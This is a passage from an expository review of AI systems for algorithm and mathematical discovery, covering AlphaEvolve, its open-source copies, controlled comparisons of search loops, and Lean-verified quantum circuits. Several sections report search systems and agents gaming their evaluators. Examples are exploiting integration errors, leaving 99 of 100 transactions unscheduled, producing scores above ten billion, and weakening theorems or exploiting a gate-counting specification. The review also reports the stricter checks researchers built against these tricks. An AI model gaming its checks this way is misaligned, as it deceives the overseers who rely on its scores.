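Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), including the mathematician Terence Tao, made a larger comparison in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. They ran AlphaEvolve 50 times with a cheap model and 20 times with an expensive one on a problem about autocorrelations, which measure how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls to reach the same quality, but it cost about a fifteenth as much per unit of text read and a thirtieth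 as much per unit written, so it was still much cheaper overall. With the cheap model, AlphaEvolve beat the best published result for a few dollars.

On a harder problem, finding small Nikodym sets, the cheap model never produced the most elaborate constructions. So a stronger model seems to help AlphaEvolve, unlike FunSearch, especially on difficult problems. On easy ones, it mainly reduces the number of attempts. But Georgiev and colleagues also saw runs with only expensive models do worse than runs that sometimes used a cheap one, perhaps because a weaker model adds variety.

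### Google's data centres and Gemini's training

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. The results are easier to interpret than most benchmark scores because the baseline is usually code that Google's engineers had already optimised.

The first task was assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while it still has processors free, or the reverse, which leaves capacity that no job can use. AlphaEvolve evolved a new rule for ranking the machines that could take a job. If the job would use a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is −(c + m + m/c + c/m). The machine with the highest score comes first.

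The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal, and to more otherwise. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free gets a score of −3, because the job would use half of each. A machine with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free gets a lower score, −4.875, because the job would use half of the free processors but only an eighth of the free memory, which could leave a lot of memory stranded.

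The team developed the rule on a simulator with past workloads and tested it on more recent ones before Google deployed it. In measurements after deployment, it recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources compared with the previous rule. Novikov and colleagues preferred it to a solution from deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and because engineers can read it, predict what it will do and debug it. In this case, a general model that writes code had an advantage over a purpose-trained network beyond performance, because its solution was easier to understand and maintain.

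The second task was to speed up the training of Gemini itself. Training a large model involves multiplying enormous matrices, which the chip processes in smaller tiles. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on the hardware. AlphaEvolve used half of a collection of real matrix shapes to evolve a rule for choosing the size, and the team tested the rule on the other half. The new rule made the multiplication routine 23 percent faster on average than a rule designed by experts, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. These figures imply that the routine accounts for only about a twentieth of the training time. The rule does not change the arithmetic, so it cannot make the results wrong.

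This is a direct, if modest, case of AI making its own training more efficient. The saved labour may matter as much as the 1 percent. Both the white paper and the announcement say the work took days, but the white paper says it previously took several months, while the announcement says weeks.

FlashAttention is a widely used routine for the attention step in transformers. AlphaEvolve also sped up one configuration of it by 32 percent, and the code around it by 15 percent. It edited instructions that a compiler had already optimised and that people rarely touch. The evaluator compared outputs only on random inputs, so human experts checked that the final version was correct for all inputs.

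AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in an upcoming TPU, and Google's designers accepted the change. This hardware result is weaker than it sounds because, according to the white paper, tools used later in the design process found the same saving independently.

### From 50 mathematical problems to 67

Novikov and colleagues also applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75 percent of them and beat it in about 20 percent. Some gains were tiny. In Paul Erdős's minimum overlap problem, for example, the upper bound fell from 0.380927 to 0.380924.

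The goal in most of these problems is to find an object, such as an arrangement of spheres, rather than an algorithm. AlphaEvolve usually evolved a search program to find it, as it did for matrix multiplication. Each program receives the best object found so far and has a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, to improve it. One slow, compute-intensive call to the model can therefore produce a program that runs millions of trials, each needing little compute. Early programs tend to make large improvements, and later ones tend to make finer adjustments.

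Georgiev and colleagues extended this work to 67 problems and reported failures as well as successes. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and improved several. The following examples show the range:

| Problem | Best other result | AlphaEvolve | Help from the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 | none reported |
| An autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9016 | 0.961 | none reported |
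| Difference bases (lower is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | code for a known construction |
| An uncertainty principle (lower is better) | 0.3102 | 0.3216 | a suggested form for the solution |
| Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality (higher is better) | 1.5675, the exact answer | 1.533 | hints from an earlier paper |

A quick AlphaEvolve run raised the autocorrelation bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962, and two other researchers then independently reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods. When Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve run longer, it also arrived at gradient-based methods within hours, and it eventually reached 0.961 with a function made of 50,000 steps.

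People contributed the decisive idea for AlphaEvolve's result on difference bases. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n, and the aim is to make the set as small as possible. AlphaEvolve could not beat the record on its own, but it did after the researchers gave it code for Singer difference sets, an existing mathematical construction.

Even a small hint could greatly improve AlphaEvolve's results. In one version of the Nikodym problem, set in a plane of q² points, the best known sets leave out about q^(3/2) points. AlphaEvolve's first sets left out far fewer, on the order of q log q. When the researchers told it what size was possible, but not how to achieve it, its results improved at once and eventually matched that size. Georgiev and colleagues also write that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used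 it. They spent at most a few hours on average preparing a problem, but getting the best results can take far longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve in mathematics, reports that subject experts spent many months refining their goals and scoring rules as unexpected results exposed constraints they had not stated.

AlphaEvolve may have matched some known results more through memory than through search. On several classical inequalities, it produced the right type of function within one or two attempts, and Georgiev and colleagues think the language model recognised the problem. They saw no sign of this on the Hardy–Littlewood inequality, and there AlphaEvolve never reached the known answer.

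The study also describes evaluators that AlphaEvolve exploited. In the first problem the researchers tried, the scoring program estimated integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always ended up with a very irregular function that exploited errors in the estimate to get an impossibly high score. The researchers would now allow only step functions with fixed widths, which prevent this. Other evaluators checked a condition such as positivity only at selected points, or relied on the unreliable judgement of a cheap language model. Making an evaluator stricter can also make it slower. For the uncertainty principle, the team had a fast version that used rounded arithmetic and could be exploited, and a slower, more reliable version that used exact fractions.

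The most complete success combined three systems. In a grid with three coordinates, where arithmetic wraps around at a prime number p, a Kakeya set contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a rule for building small Kakeya sets for every p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Their size is at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8, slightly better than the best earlier bound. The evaluator had scored each program on many large primes to encourage a general rule. Gemini Deep Think, a version of Gemini for difficult reasoning, then proved the formula, and DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof turned the proof into Lean code. In four dimensions the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians checked it by hand.

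Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding results that were within reach of existing mathematics but that nobody had had time to work out. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights.

### Google's report after one year

In May 2026 DeepMind published a list of newer applications, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Among them are:

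- DNA sequencing: AlphaEvolve improved DeepConsensus, a neural network that corrects sequencing errors, and errors in detecting genetic variants fell by 30 percent.
- Electricity grids: a neural network that plans power flows found workable solutions in over 88 percent of cases, up from 14 percent.
- Databases: in Google's Spanner database, the amount of data written to storage for each unit of data in the original request fell by 20 percent.
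- Chip design: AlphaEvolve became a regular tool for designing TPUs. It also found better rules for deciding what a cache should discard, in two days instead of months.
- Commercial customers, who can use AlphaEvolve as a cloud service: the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and FM Logistic shortened its routes by 10.4 percent compared with an already optimised solution.

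These figures are harder to assess than those in the white paper, because the report is a short overview that mostly leaves out how the teams measured the gains, how many attempts failed and how much work people put in. A rise from 14 to 88 percent, for example, may partly reflect a weak starting point. The range of fields is still good evidence that one system can be useful for many unrelated problems.

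Several applications also complicate the contrast between general and specialised AI. Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* contrasted AlphaEvolve with hand-designed systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. But DeepConsensus and the grid model are also specialised neural networks, and they remained in use after AlphaEvolve improved them. The general model took over part of the engineers' work of designing these networks, which still performed the scientific task.

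## Open copies and controlled comparisons: model, search loop or evaluator?

Google has not released AlphaEvolve's code, so other researchers have written their own versions. OpenEvolve, an open-source program by Asankhaya Sharma, follows the published description. ShinkaEvolve, from the company Sakana AI, is designed to need fewer model outputs. Google tested AlphaEvolve's parts on only two tasks. Outsiders have used the open copies to run many more experiments that change the model, the search loop or the evaluator.

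The experimental results are most consistent on the search loop. At equal budgets, elaborate evolutionary methods do little better than much simpler loops, and how people state and score a problem often matters more. The model has to be reasonably capable, but the results conflict on how much a stronger one helps beyond that.

The copies can produce new mathematics. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to study how many 1s a grid of 0s and 1s can contain if no three rows and three columns cross only in 1s. For 11 rows and 22 columns, earlier work had proved that the maximum is at most 121, and OpenEvolve found a grid that reaches it. The paper settled three cases this way and gave lower bounds for 41 more, at $15 to $30 per case. The search reached the right number in only four of seven cases with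 known answers, so some of the 41 bounds are probably below the true maximum.

### Why the best of many attempts misleads

Papers in this field usually report the best score from a search, which depends on the number of attempts. Suppose method A always scores 82, while method B scores 70, 80 or 90 with equal probability. B averages 80, and in a single run A scores higher two times out of three. If each method gets five runs and only the best one counts, B reaches 90 with probability 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87 percent, and its expected best score is 88.6. The extra runs alone make B look clearly better than A.

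The effect can be large. In Smith's experiments on finding patterns in DNA, a single attempt by the model scored 0.764 on average, but the expected best of 15 attempts was 0.846. Comparing the best of 15 runs of a new system with one run of an old one would show an improvement even if the two systems were identical.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, measured how much this matters for comparisons between search loops. They ran OpenEvolve and two newer loops, EvoX and AdaEvolve, 40 times each for 200 rounds on five tasks, always with the model gpt-5-mini. One task, Cloudcast, is to plan cheap data transfers between cloud data centres. A higher score is better:

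| Search loop | Average of one run | Expected best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

EvoX ranks last after one run and first after 40. Most studies run each method between one and three times, so their rankings may not hold with a different number of runs. Longer runs were not always worthwhile either. On a database scheduling task, AdaEvolve did best with runs of about 40 rounds, and the remaining 160 rounds would have been better used for new runs.

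Luck matters even more when scores are noisy. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, had several systems design procedures for answering competition mathematics questions with a small model. Each system chose the procedure that did best on a small set of trial questions, and the accuracy of the chosen procedures then dropped by more than 10 percent on new questions. Part of the drop probably came from harder questions. But a hand-written rule that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer lost only about 5 percent, and it beat every procedure chosen this way.

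### Changing the search loop

Gideoni and colleagues also compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. In the first, the model writes many complete programs independently, and the best is kept. In the second, the model is shown a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models with a budget of $20 per problem.

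Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the second method did so on six. The second method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, probably with a smaller budget. But none of the methods came close to AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres for the kissing number in 11 dimensions. ShinkaEvolve reached 402 and the simple methods reached 438. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so some of the individual wins and losses could be due to chance.

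Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, made a larger comparison with repeated runs. Their baseline was a greedy loop that always asks the model to modify the best program so far. They added parts of more elaborate loops one at a time, giving 30 loops in all, and tested them with four open models on three mathematical problems. The experiment used 3.1 million model outputs, divided equally among the loops for each combination of model and problem.

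No loop was reliably better than the greedy one. The most promising loop picked a random earlier program instead of the best one 20 percent of the time. Its advantage had a p-value of 0.02, which rose to 0.68 after correcting for the number of loops tested. The full OpenEvolve recipe came last. Scores did improve when 12 runs were started with different loops and cut to five, two and finally one as results came in. This takes as much computing as five complete runs, and it raised the average score from 84.35 percent for five greedy runs to 85.75 percent.

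Feedback may still be useful despite these results, since the greedy loop also builds on its best program. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) gave OpenEvolve and independent sampling the same model and 25,600 attempts each. Independent sampling did better on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, where it beat AlphaEvolve's bound, but OpenEvolve did better on two autocorrelation inequalities. OpenEvolve was at some disadvantage because its prompts grew so long that many answers ran out of space.

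A different kind of change to the loop has produced larger gains. OpenEvolve asks the model for one answer and scores it. A coding agent is a model that can also read files, run its code and correct mistakes before it submits anything. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, built a loop around such agents, called Vesper, and compared it with OpenEvolve. The task was to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Both loops could use 40 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write:

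| Loop | Model | Programs written | Tokens per program | Best of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | gpt-5.2-codex | 1,510 | 26,500 | 2.54142 |
| Vesper | gpt-5.2-codex | 452 | 89,600 | 2.63599 |
| OpenEvolve | gpt-5.1-codex-mini | 1,487 | 26,900 | 2.48092 |
| Vesper | gpt-5.1-codex-mini | 110 | 369,600 | 2.63586 |

Vesper wrote far fewer programs but put more work into each, and did better with both models. Two runs on one problem are weak evidence, but Oved and colleagues' results agree with them. The expected best score from 40 OpenEvolve runs with a different model was only 2.623. Reaching 2.636 doesn't require agents, though, since ShinkaEvolve and Gideoni and colleagues' second simple method came within 0.0001 of Vesper's best score using ordinary model calls.

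*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) also hands the search to the agent. The agent queries a database of everything tried so far, rather than relying on fixed code to pick earlier programs for it. It also runs its own experiments and decides what to submit next. When it gets stuck, or its record of the session becomes too expensive to reread, it writes down what it has learned and a fresh session takes over. CORAL, an earlier system, also lets long-running agents direct the search, but stores their notes in files.

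AgentDiscover beat or tied every other system on 11 mathematical and computer-systems tasks, where all the systems used Claude Opus 4.6 and could submit at most 100 programs. On the database scheduling task, OpenEvolve scored 3,774, CORAL 4,566 and AgentDiscover 4,651, so CORAL had already made most of the gain over OpenEvolve. The systems' budgets were not really equal, because an agent can run many experiments before each submission.

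A comparison at equal spending is more convincing. The systems used Claude Opus 5 to speed up a small program on a simulated processor. AgentDiscover cut the program to 1,016 cycles for $25, while the best of four other systems reached 1,098 cycles for $118. Each figure comes from a single run.

Smith's *The Little Scientist*, which also uses an agent, seems to support the opposite conclusion. After the search had produced a good algorithm, Smith tested which parts of the loop had helped. The full version made the agent state a hypothesis, predict the score, write the code and explain any difference between prediction and result. Smith compared ten versions of the loop, with ten runs of 15 rounds each, against independent attempts by the same model.

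Seven of the ten versions did not beat the best of 15 independent attempts. The full version was clearly worse, scoring 0.794 against an expected 0.846, and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version, which scored 0.890, gave the agent only the problem, the interface to the evaluator, a baseline and its last attempt. Smith concludes that such agents mostly sample what the model learned in training.

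Smith's comparison tested whether a prescribed sequence of steps around the agent helped, and mostly it did not. It did not test whether careful work on each program helps, because each "independent attempt" was itself a long agent session that used about a million tokens. The results therefore conflict less with the other agent studies than they seem to, and all three studies are compatible with giving a capable agent time and tools but few instructions on how to search.

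AgentDiscover relies on its database of past attempts, but giving Vesper's agents a similar database brought no clear benefit, perhaps because the agents used up tokens reading it.

### Changing the model

Few studies change only the model. Gupta and colleagues' data come close, because all four models ran in the same greedy loop. The table shows the expected best score of five runs, in percent. The aim in the Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

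| Model | Parameters | Outputs per run | Circle packing | Heilbronn | Second autocorrelation inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 1,600 | 78.42 | 24.50 | 95.38 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 1,600 | 93.60 | 56.05 | 96.09 |
| gpt-oss | 20 billion | 320 | 98.63 | 91.29 | 96.59 |
| gpt-oss | 120 billion | 160 | 97.56 | 89.80 | 94.27 |

On the Heilbronn problem, the 20-billion-parameter model scored almost four times as high as the smallest model, using a fifth as many attempts. No change of search loop had a comparable effect. The largest model did no better than the second largest, but it had only half as many attempts, so the table can't show whether the benefit of a stronger model stops at that size.

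Ishibashi and colleagues' results suggest that how much a better model helps depends on the loop and the problem. In OpenEvolve, replacing the cheap model with the expensive one raised the circle-packing score by 0.06. In Vesper, the same change made almost no difference to the final score, although it raised the total cost from $42 to $391. Both models were close to the best known packing by then, so the stronger one had little room to do better. Bhan and colleagues report that cheap models were good enough to design a first program for their grid problem, but that getting close to the upper bounds took Claude Opus 4.6. They did not test this with a controlled comparison.

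Another approach is to train a small open model on the problem while it searches. ThetaEvolve does this with an 8-billion-parameter model inside an evolutionary loop. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' TTT-Discover (TTT is short for test-time training) uses gpt-oss-120b. It makes 50 rounds of 512 attempts and updates the model by reinforcement learning after each round. As in AlphaTensor, one excellent solution is worth more than a good average, so the training gives the best attempts much more weight. A run costs about $500.

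Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, asked whether the training is necessary. They kept the search loops of TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve but left the model unchanged. Instead, the model regularly writes down practical lessons from failed programs and ideas from successful ones, and later prompts include the relevant notes. Three problems allow a comparison across systems:

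| System | Model | Erdős overlap (lower is better) | First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |
| TTT-Discover | Qwen3-8B | 0.380932 | 1.50525 | 0.9472 |
| Notes instead of training | Qwen3-8B | 0.380927 | 1.50433 | 0.9492 |
| Independent attempts | gpt-oss-120b | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
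| OpenEvolve | gpt-oss-120b | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
| TTT-Discover | gpt-oss-120b | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
| Notes instead of training | gpt-oss-120b | 0.380862 | 1.50275 | 0.9608 |
| AgentDiscover | Claude Opus 4.6 and 5 | 0.38077 | 1.50274 | 0.9628 |

Liu and colleagues got better scores with the notes than with training in all nine comparisons, and with the 8-billion-parameter model the notes needed 83 to 85 percent less computation. Adding training to the notes worsened the results on both problems where the team tried it. However, the margins are tiny, and the training scores come from the original papers, not from new runs under the same conditions.

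The evidence that training helps is stronger for writing fast routines for graphics processors. TTT-Discover's version of a routine used in AlphaFold ran in 1,161 microseconds on an Nvidia H100. The best human entry in a competition took 1,371 microseconds, and the best of 25,600 attempts without training took 5,390. Liu and colleagues did not test this task.

A frozen frontier model can also produce fast code, though. With GPT-6 Sol and a budget of $10, AgentDiscover produced a version that ran in 2,080 microseconds on an A100 chip, compared with 2,198 for TTT-Discover's version, which its researchers had tuned for the newer H100. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a cheaper form of training that trains only an 8-billion-parameter model to suggest changes, while a frozen 120-billion-parameter model writes the code. On one task, this cost about 58 percent less than training the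 large model and scored 83.19, compared with 83.72.

So a modest open model can match or beat AlphaEvolve's 2025 results with Gemini. The model may still matter, because gpt-oss-120b is newer than Gemini 2.0 and reasons at length before it answers. Within each method in the table, the larger open model did better on all three problems. Moving from that model to Claude made a visible difference on the Erdős problem but almost none on the first autocorrelation inequality, even though AgentDiscover could search the web on both autocorrelation problems.

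A low price can also mislead readers about what the model contributed. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reports ten new circle-packing records for $27.72, using Claude Fable 5.1, a home computer and about 400 lines of Python. In each round, the model receives the best solver so far, its scores and the last 12 ideas, and writes a complete replacement. The new records, for packings of 101 to 114 circles, beat the old ones by 2.4 to 5.4 percent. Packomania, the public list of such records, accepted them.

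However, Sander's own table shows that the starting program had already broken all ten records before the loop made its first paid call to the model. That program was a standard numerical optimiser that tries many random starting points. Over the next 14 rounds, the total score across 12 packings rose by only about 1 percent, from 59.39 to 59.98, and nearly all of that gain came from the first $5 spent. The system set no record for 26 or 32 circles, which many groups have studied. The old records for larger numbers of circles were probably weak because few people had worked on them.

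### Changing the problem statement and the evaluator

One of AlphaEvolve's problems is an uncertainty inequality in which a smaller bound is better. In the original form, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions and make it easier to optimise. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. The human reformulation therefore improved the bound by about 20 times as much as the search had.

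Hints in the prompt also affect results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert advice, such as where to place large circles and which optimisation software to use. ShinkaEvolve found its best known packing in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three with a minimal prompt. A comparison between systems that use different prompts may therefore measure the advice instead of the search.

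*Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), which examines AI in computer-systems research, predicts that human researchers will concentrate on formulating problems and setting the direction as AI takes over the search for algorithms. This includes writing sound evaluators, which can be hard, as one task in the associated benchmark shows. A program must order 100 database transactions so that they finish quickly. The evaluator checks for invalid or repeated transactions, but not for missing ones.

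Oved and colleagues discovered the gap when AdaEvolve produced a score of 21,277, more than four times any earlier result. The program scheduled one transaction and left out the other 99. OpenEvolve's best program, which scored 4,973, left out about 45 transactions in one of its three test workloads. Only EvoX's best program scheduled every transaction, and it ranked last, with 4,386. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the most extreme exploit, so a single run would have had a 95 percent chance of missing it. More attempts make such exploits more likely, and keeping only the highest-scoring program selects for them.

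A faulty evaluator can also exaggerate the difference between systems that appear to solve the task. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that the standard evaluator for a signal-processing task gave high scores to programs that didn't solve it. Under that evaluator, AgentDiscover scored 0.9259 and CORAL 0.8229. After the researchers corrected it, the gap narrowed, with AgentDiscover at 0.7948 and CORAL at 0.7790.

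Even without an outright error, a search can adapt too closely to its test. Smith's agents worked with a small benchmark, and the minimal loop's advantage disappeared when Smith later scored their algorithms on a larger one. The loop's best algorithm scored 0.874, against 0.876 for the best independent attempt and 0.877 for the full version of the loop. In one run of another version, the score on the larger benchmark fell from 0.844 to 0.699 as the program adapted to the small one.

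Stronger models may make this problem worse. In Ishibashi and colleagues' circle-packing experiments, a second agent inspected each program for tricks and flagged 8 to 17 percent of those written by gpt-5.2-codex, but none by the cheaper gpt-5.1-codex-mini. Without this inspection, the stronger model's programs reached scores above ten billion on a problem where the best genuine answer is about 2.636. Scores that high are easy to notice, but a false score of 2.64 would have looked like a new record.

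## Quantum circuits: from AlphaTensor-Quantum to teams of Gemini agents

DeepMind has applied both specialised and general AI to quantum computing. In 2024 it presented AlphaTensor-Quantum, a specialised descendant of AlphaTensor that simplifies quantum circuits. In November 2026 DeepMind and Google Quantum AI published quantum programs that teams of Gemini 4 agents had designed. The later work also uses a different kind of evaluator, which checks mathematical proofs instead of running the candidate programs.

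### Why a few gates dominate the cost

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, each of which can hold a combination of 0 and 1. Together, n qubits can hold a combination of all 2ⁿ strings of n bits. A quantum circuit is a sequence of elementary operations called gates. Physical qubits are unreliable, so large machines will have to build each dependable "logical" qubit out of many physical ones and correct errors continually. On such machines, the Clifford gates need fairly few resources. One of them is the CNOT, which flips one qubit if another is 1. But an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit that contains only Clifford gates, so a useful quantum computer needs at least one other gate, usually the T gate. Applying a T gate uses up a magic state, a special quantum state that takes a lot of resources to prepare. Ruiz, Laakkonen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum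 circuit optimization with AlphaTensor*, estimate that a T gate takes about a hundred times the resources of a CNOT between neighbouring qubits. The Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1, also requires magic states. Arithmetic needs many Toffoli gates, and each takes seven T gates if built directly, or the equivalent of two with extra qubits and the best known way of preparing magic states.

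### Removing T gates with a tensor game

AlphaTensor-Quantum takes an existing circuit and looks for an equivalent one with fewer T gates. In a circuit of CNOT and T gates, each T gate acts on the sum, modulo 2, of the values of certain qubits. A list u marks these qubits with ones and the rest with zeros. As in AlphaTensor, the list defines a simple block, whose cell (i, j, k) holds uᵢ × uⱼ × uₖ. Adding the blocks of all the T gates modulo 2 gives the circuit's signature tensor, and two circuits with the same signature tensor differ only in Clifford gates. Writing the same tensor as a sum of fewer blocks therefore gives an equivalent circuit with fewer T gates.

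For example, two T gates with the same list cancel modulo 2, and two T gates in a row indeed make a Clifford gate. The tensor of a Toffoli gate has a 1 only in the six cells whose three coordinates are all different. The tensors built from the seven non-zero lists of three bits add up to this tensor modulo 2, with one list for each of the seven T gates.

The original preprint, *Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor* (2024), describes three main changes to AlphaTensor. A move is now one list instead of three, which reduces the number of possible moves for 30 qubits from about 10²⁷ to about a billion. A new neural network exploits the symmetry of the tensor and can handle up to 72 qubits. The third change adds gadgets, which are known ways to build certain gates with fewer resources and come from outside the tensor framework. The game checks whether the latest moves complete a gadget.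 If seven moves form a Toffoli gate, the total penalty is two points instead of seven.

People supplied the starting circuits, the encoding, the gadgets and 5 million artificial training examples, most of which contained planted gadgets. They trained the system separately for each type of circuit, using 256 TPU cores, plus about 3,600 more TPUs to play the games. The table gives the number of T gates for three circuits from a standard benchmark. The last two columns count a Toffoli gate as two T gates.

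| Circuit | Best earlier optimiser | AlphaTensor-Quantum | Original circuit, with gadgets | AlphaTensor-Quantum, with gadgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication in a finite field with 2¹⁰ elements | 350 | 196 | 200 | 92 |
| 6-bit adder | 37 | 37 | 22 | 12 |
| A small Grover search | 44 | 152 | 96 | 66 |

AlphaTensor-Quantum achieved its best result on multiplication in finite fields, which matters for attacks on elliptic-curve cryptography. In a field with 2ᵐ elements, the original circuits need m² Toffoli gates. For the sizes tested, AlphaTensor-Quantum's circuits need roughly m^1.58, the same growth as Karatsuba's classical multiplication method of 1962. Ruiz and colleagues knew of no quantum version of that method for these fields. They did have to help the system by using a special version of the game that completes a Toffoli gate automatically after three suitable moves.

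For most other applications, AlphaTensor-Quantum matched the best human designs but did not improve on them. In 2018 Craig Gidney halved the number of T gates in a 2004 adder with a trick that uses measurements to erase intermediate results. Starting from the older adder, AlphaTensor-Quantum reached the same number without being given the trick, but it relied on gadgets and extra qubits that people had supplied. The method struggles with circuits that grow too large, as the Grover circuit in the table shows. Preparing a circuit for the game adds qubits, and the researchers had to split any circuit that grew beyond 60 qubits and optimise the pieces separately.

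In *Reusability Report*, Zen, Nägele and Marquardt (2025), three physicists at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, tried to reproduce AlphaTensor-Quantum's results with the partial code that DeepMind had released. Without gadgets, they matched the published T-gate counts on three small circuits. With gadgets, they matched the count on one circuit but got 12 T gates instead of 4 on each of the other two. Larger settings reduced these counts to 8 and 10. The physicists had far less computing power than DeepMind and did not know the original settings. Conventional optimisers took about 0.06 seconds for a 15-qubit circuit, while AlphaTensor-Quantum needs long training, so Zen and colleagues consider it worthwhile only for important building blocks that many programs will reuse.

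They also trained one agent on random circuits of five to eight qubits, so that it could simplify a new circuit in about 20 seconds without retraining. It beat the conventional optimisers on average for five and six qubits, but not for eight. Even this broader agent could only remove T gates.

General models were used to design quantum circuits before the Gemini 4 project. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve suggested circuits for Google's existing Willow processor that had a tenth of the error of conventionally optimised ones.

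### Proof as an evaluator

AlphaTensor-Quantum's output could be checked by comparing two tensors, without running a circuit. That works for a rewrite of an existing circuit, but not for a new algorithm that reaches the answer differently or only approximates it. Testing isn't an option either. One of the new programs uses 4,338 qubits, whose general state would take 2⁴³³⁸ numbers to write down, and no existing quantum computer could run it. Even on a machine that could, testing would be awkward. *QEDIA* (2026), which presents another system for verifying quantum programs, points out that measuring a quantum state generally changes it, and that an unknown state cannot be copied for later inspection.

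In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) therefore made the agents prove their results in Lean. For each problem, the researchers wrote a specification that defines the task, the permitted error and how to count the resources a program uses. The agents fill in the program, its resource count and two proofs, one that the program is correct and one that it uses no more resources than stated. For most of the problems, the score is the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, and lower is better.

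The proofs use a form of Hoare logic, in which a statement consists of a condition before the program runs, the program, and a condition afterwards. One starts from the desired final condition, works out what must hold before the last instruction to guarantee it, and continues backwards to the beginning. If the starting condition implies the condition derived there, the program is correct for every permitted input, which testing could not establish for circuits of this size.

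Agents could still cheat by weakening the theorem they had to prove or by adding a convenient axiom. A separate verifier therefore rechecks each submission in a clean environment against a frozen copy of the specification. This check doesn't catch flaws in the specification itself. Some agents exploited how one specification counted Toffoli gates to lower the score without improving the circuit, so the researchers and teams had to revise that specification.

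Shirobokov and colleagues describe another trap, in calculating an enzyme's energy levels. If the task had been to find only the lowest level, a program with no gates could have passed by always returning the known answer. They therefore required the same program to work for every level within a certain range, which a program that always returns the same answer cannot do.

A proof can also establish less than an engineer needs. The photochemistry program requires more than three million rotation settings. The proof shows that suitable settings exist and bounds the resources they require, but nobody has computed them yet. The same is true of the published method that the program improves on.

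### Teams, wikis and conferences

Each researcher set up either a single agent or a hierarchy with separate specialists for circuit design, error analysis and proofs. The agents received general instructions to reduce the resources required, but no ideas for the particular problem. They could use simulations and numerical optimisation. Unlike AlphaEvolve, they did not follow a fixed search loop.

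The teams shared a wiki for each problem, with the best verified program, reusable pieces of proof and notes on failed ideas. A new program normally had to lower the cost by at least 5 percent to enter the wiki, so that teams did not have to keep adapting to tiny changes. Every four hours the agents held a conference on a forum to criticise each other's proposals and discuss ideas not yet proved. One note explaining why a shortcut could not work stopped two proposals from other teams. The largest single improvement in the photochemistry task, a 34 percent cut, began as a conference proposal by one team that another team refined and proved.

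Across the three scientific simulations, Shirobokov and colleagues attribute an average of 61 percent of the improvement to ideas from within a team, 24 percent to conferences and 15 percent to the wiki. They traced the ideas afterwards and acknowledge that credit is often hard to separate. The figures therefore don't show how well isolated teams would have done with the same amount of computing.

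### The gains and their baselines

| Task | Logical qubits | T gates | Reduction in qubits × T gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine function | 245 → 100 | 440,576 → 3,698 | more than 290 times |
| Fusion: energy loss of a particle in fuel | 5,650 → 4,338 | 959 billion → 106 billion | 11.8 times |
| Photochemistry: motion in a light-driven reaction | 6,198 → 6,033 | 804 billion → 100 billion | 8.2 times |
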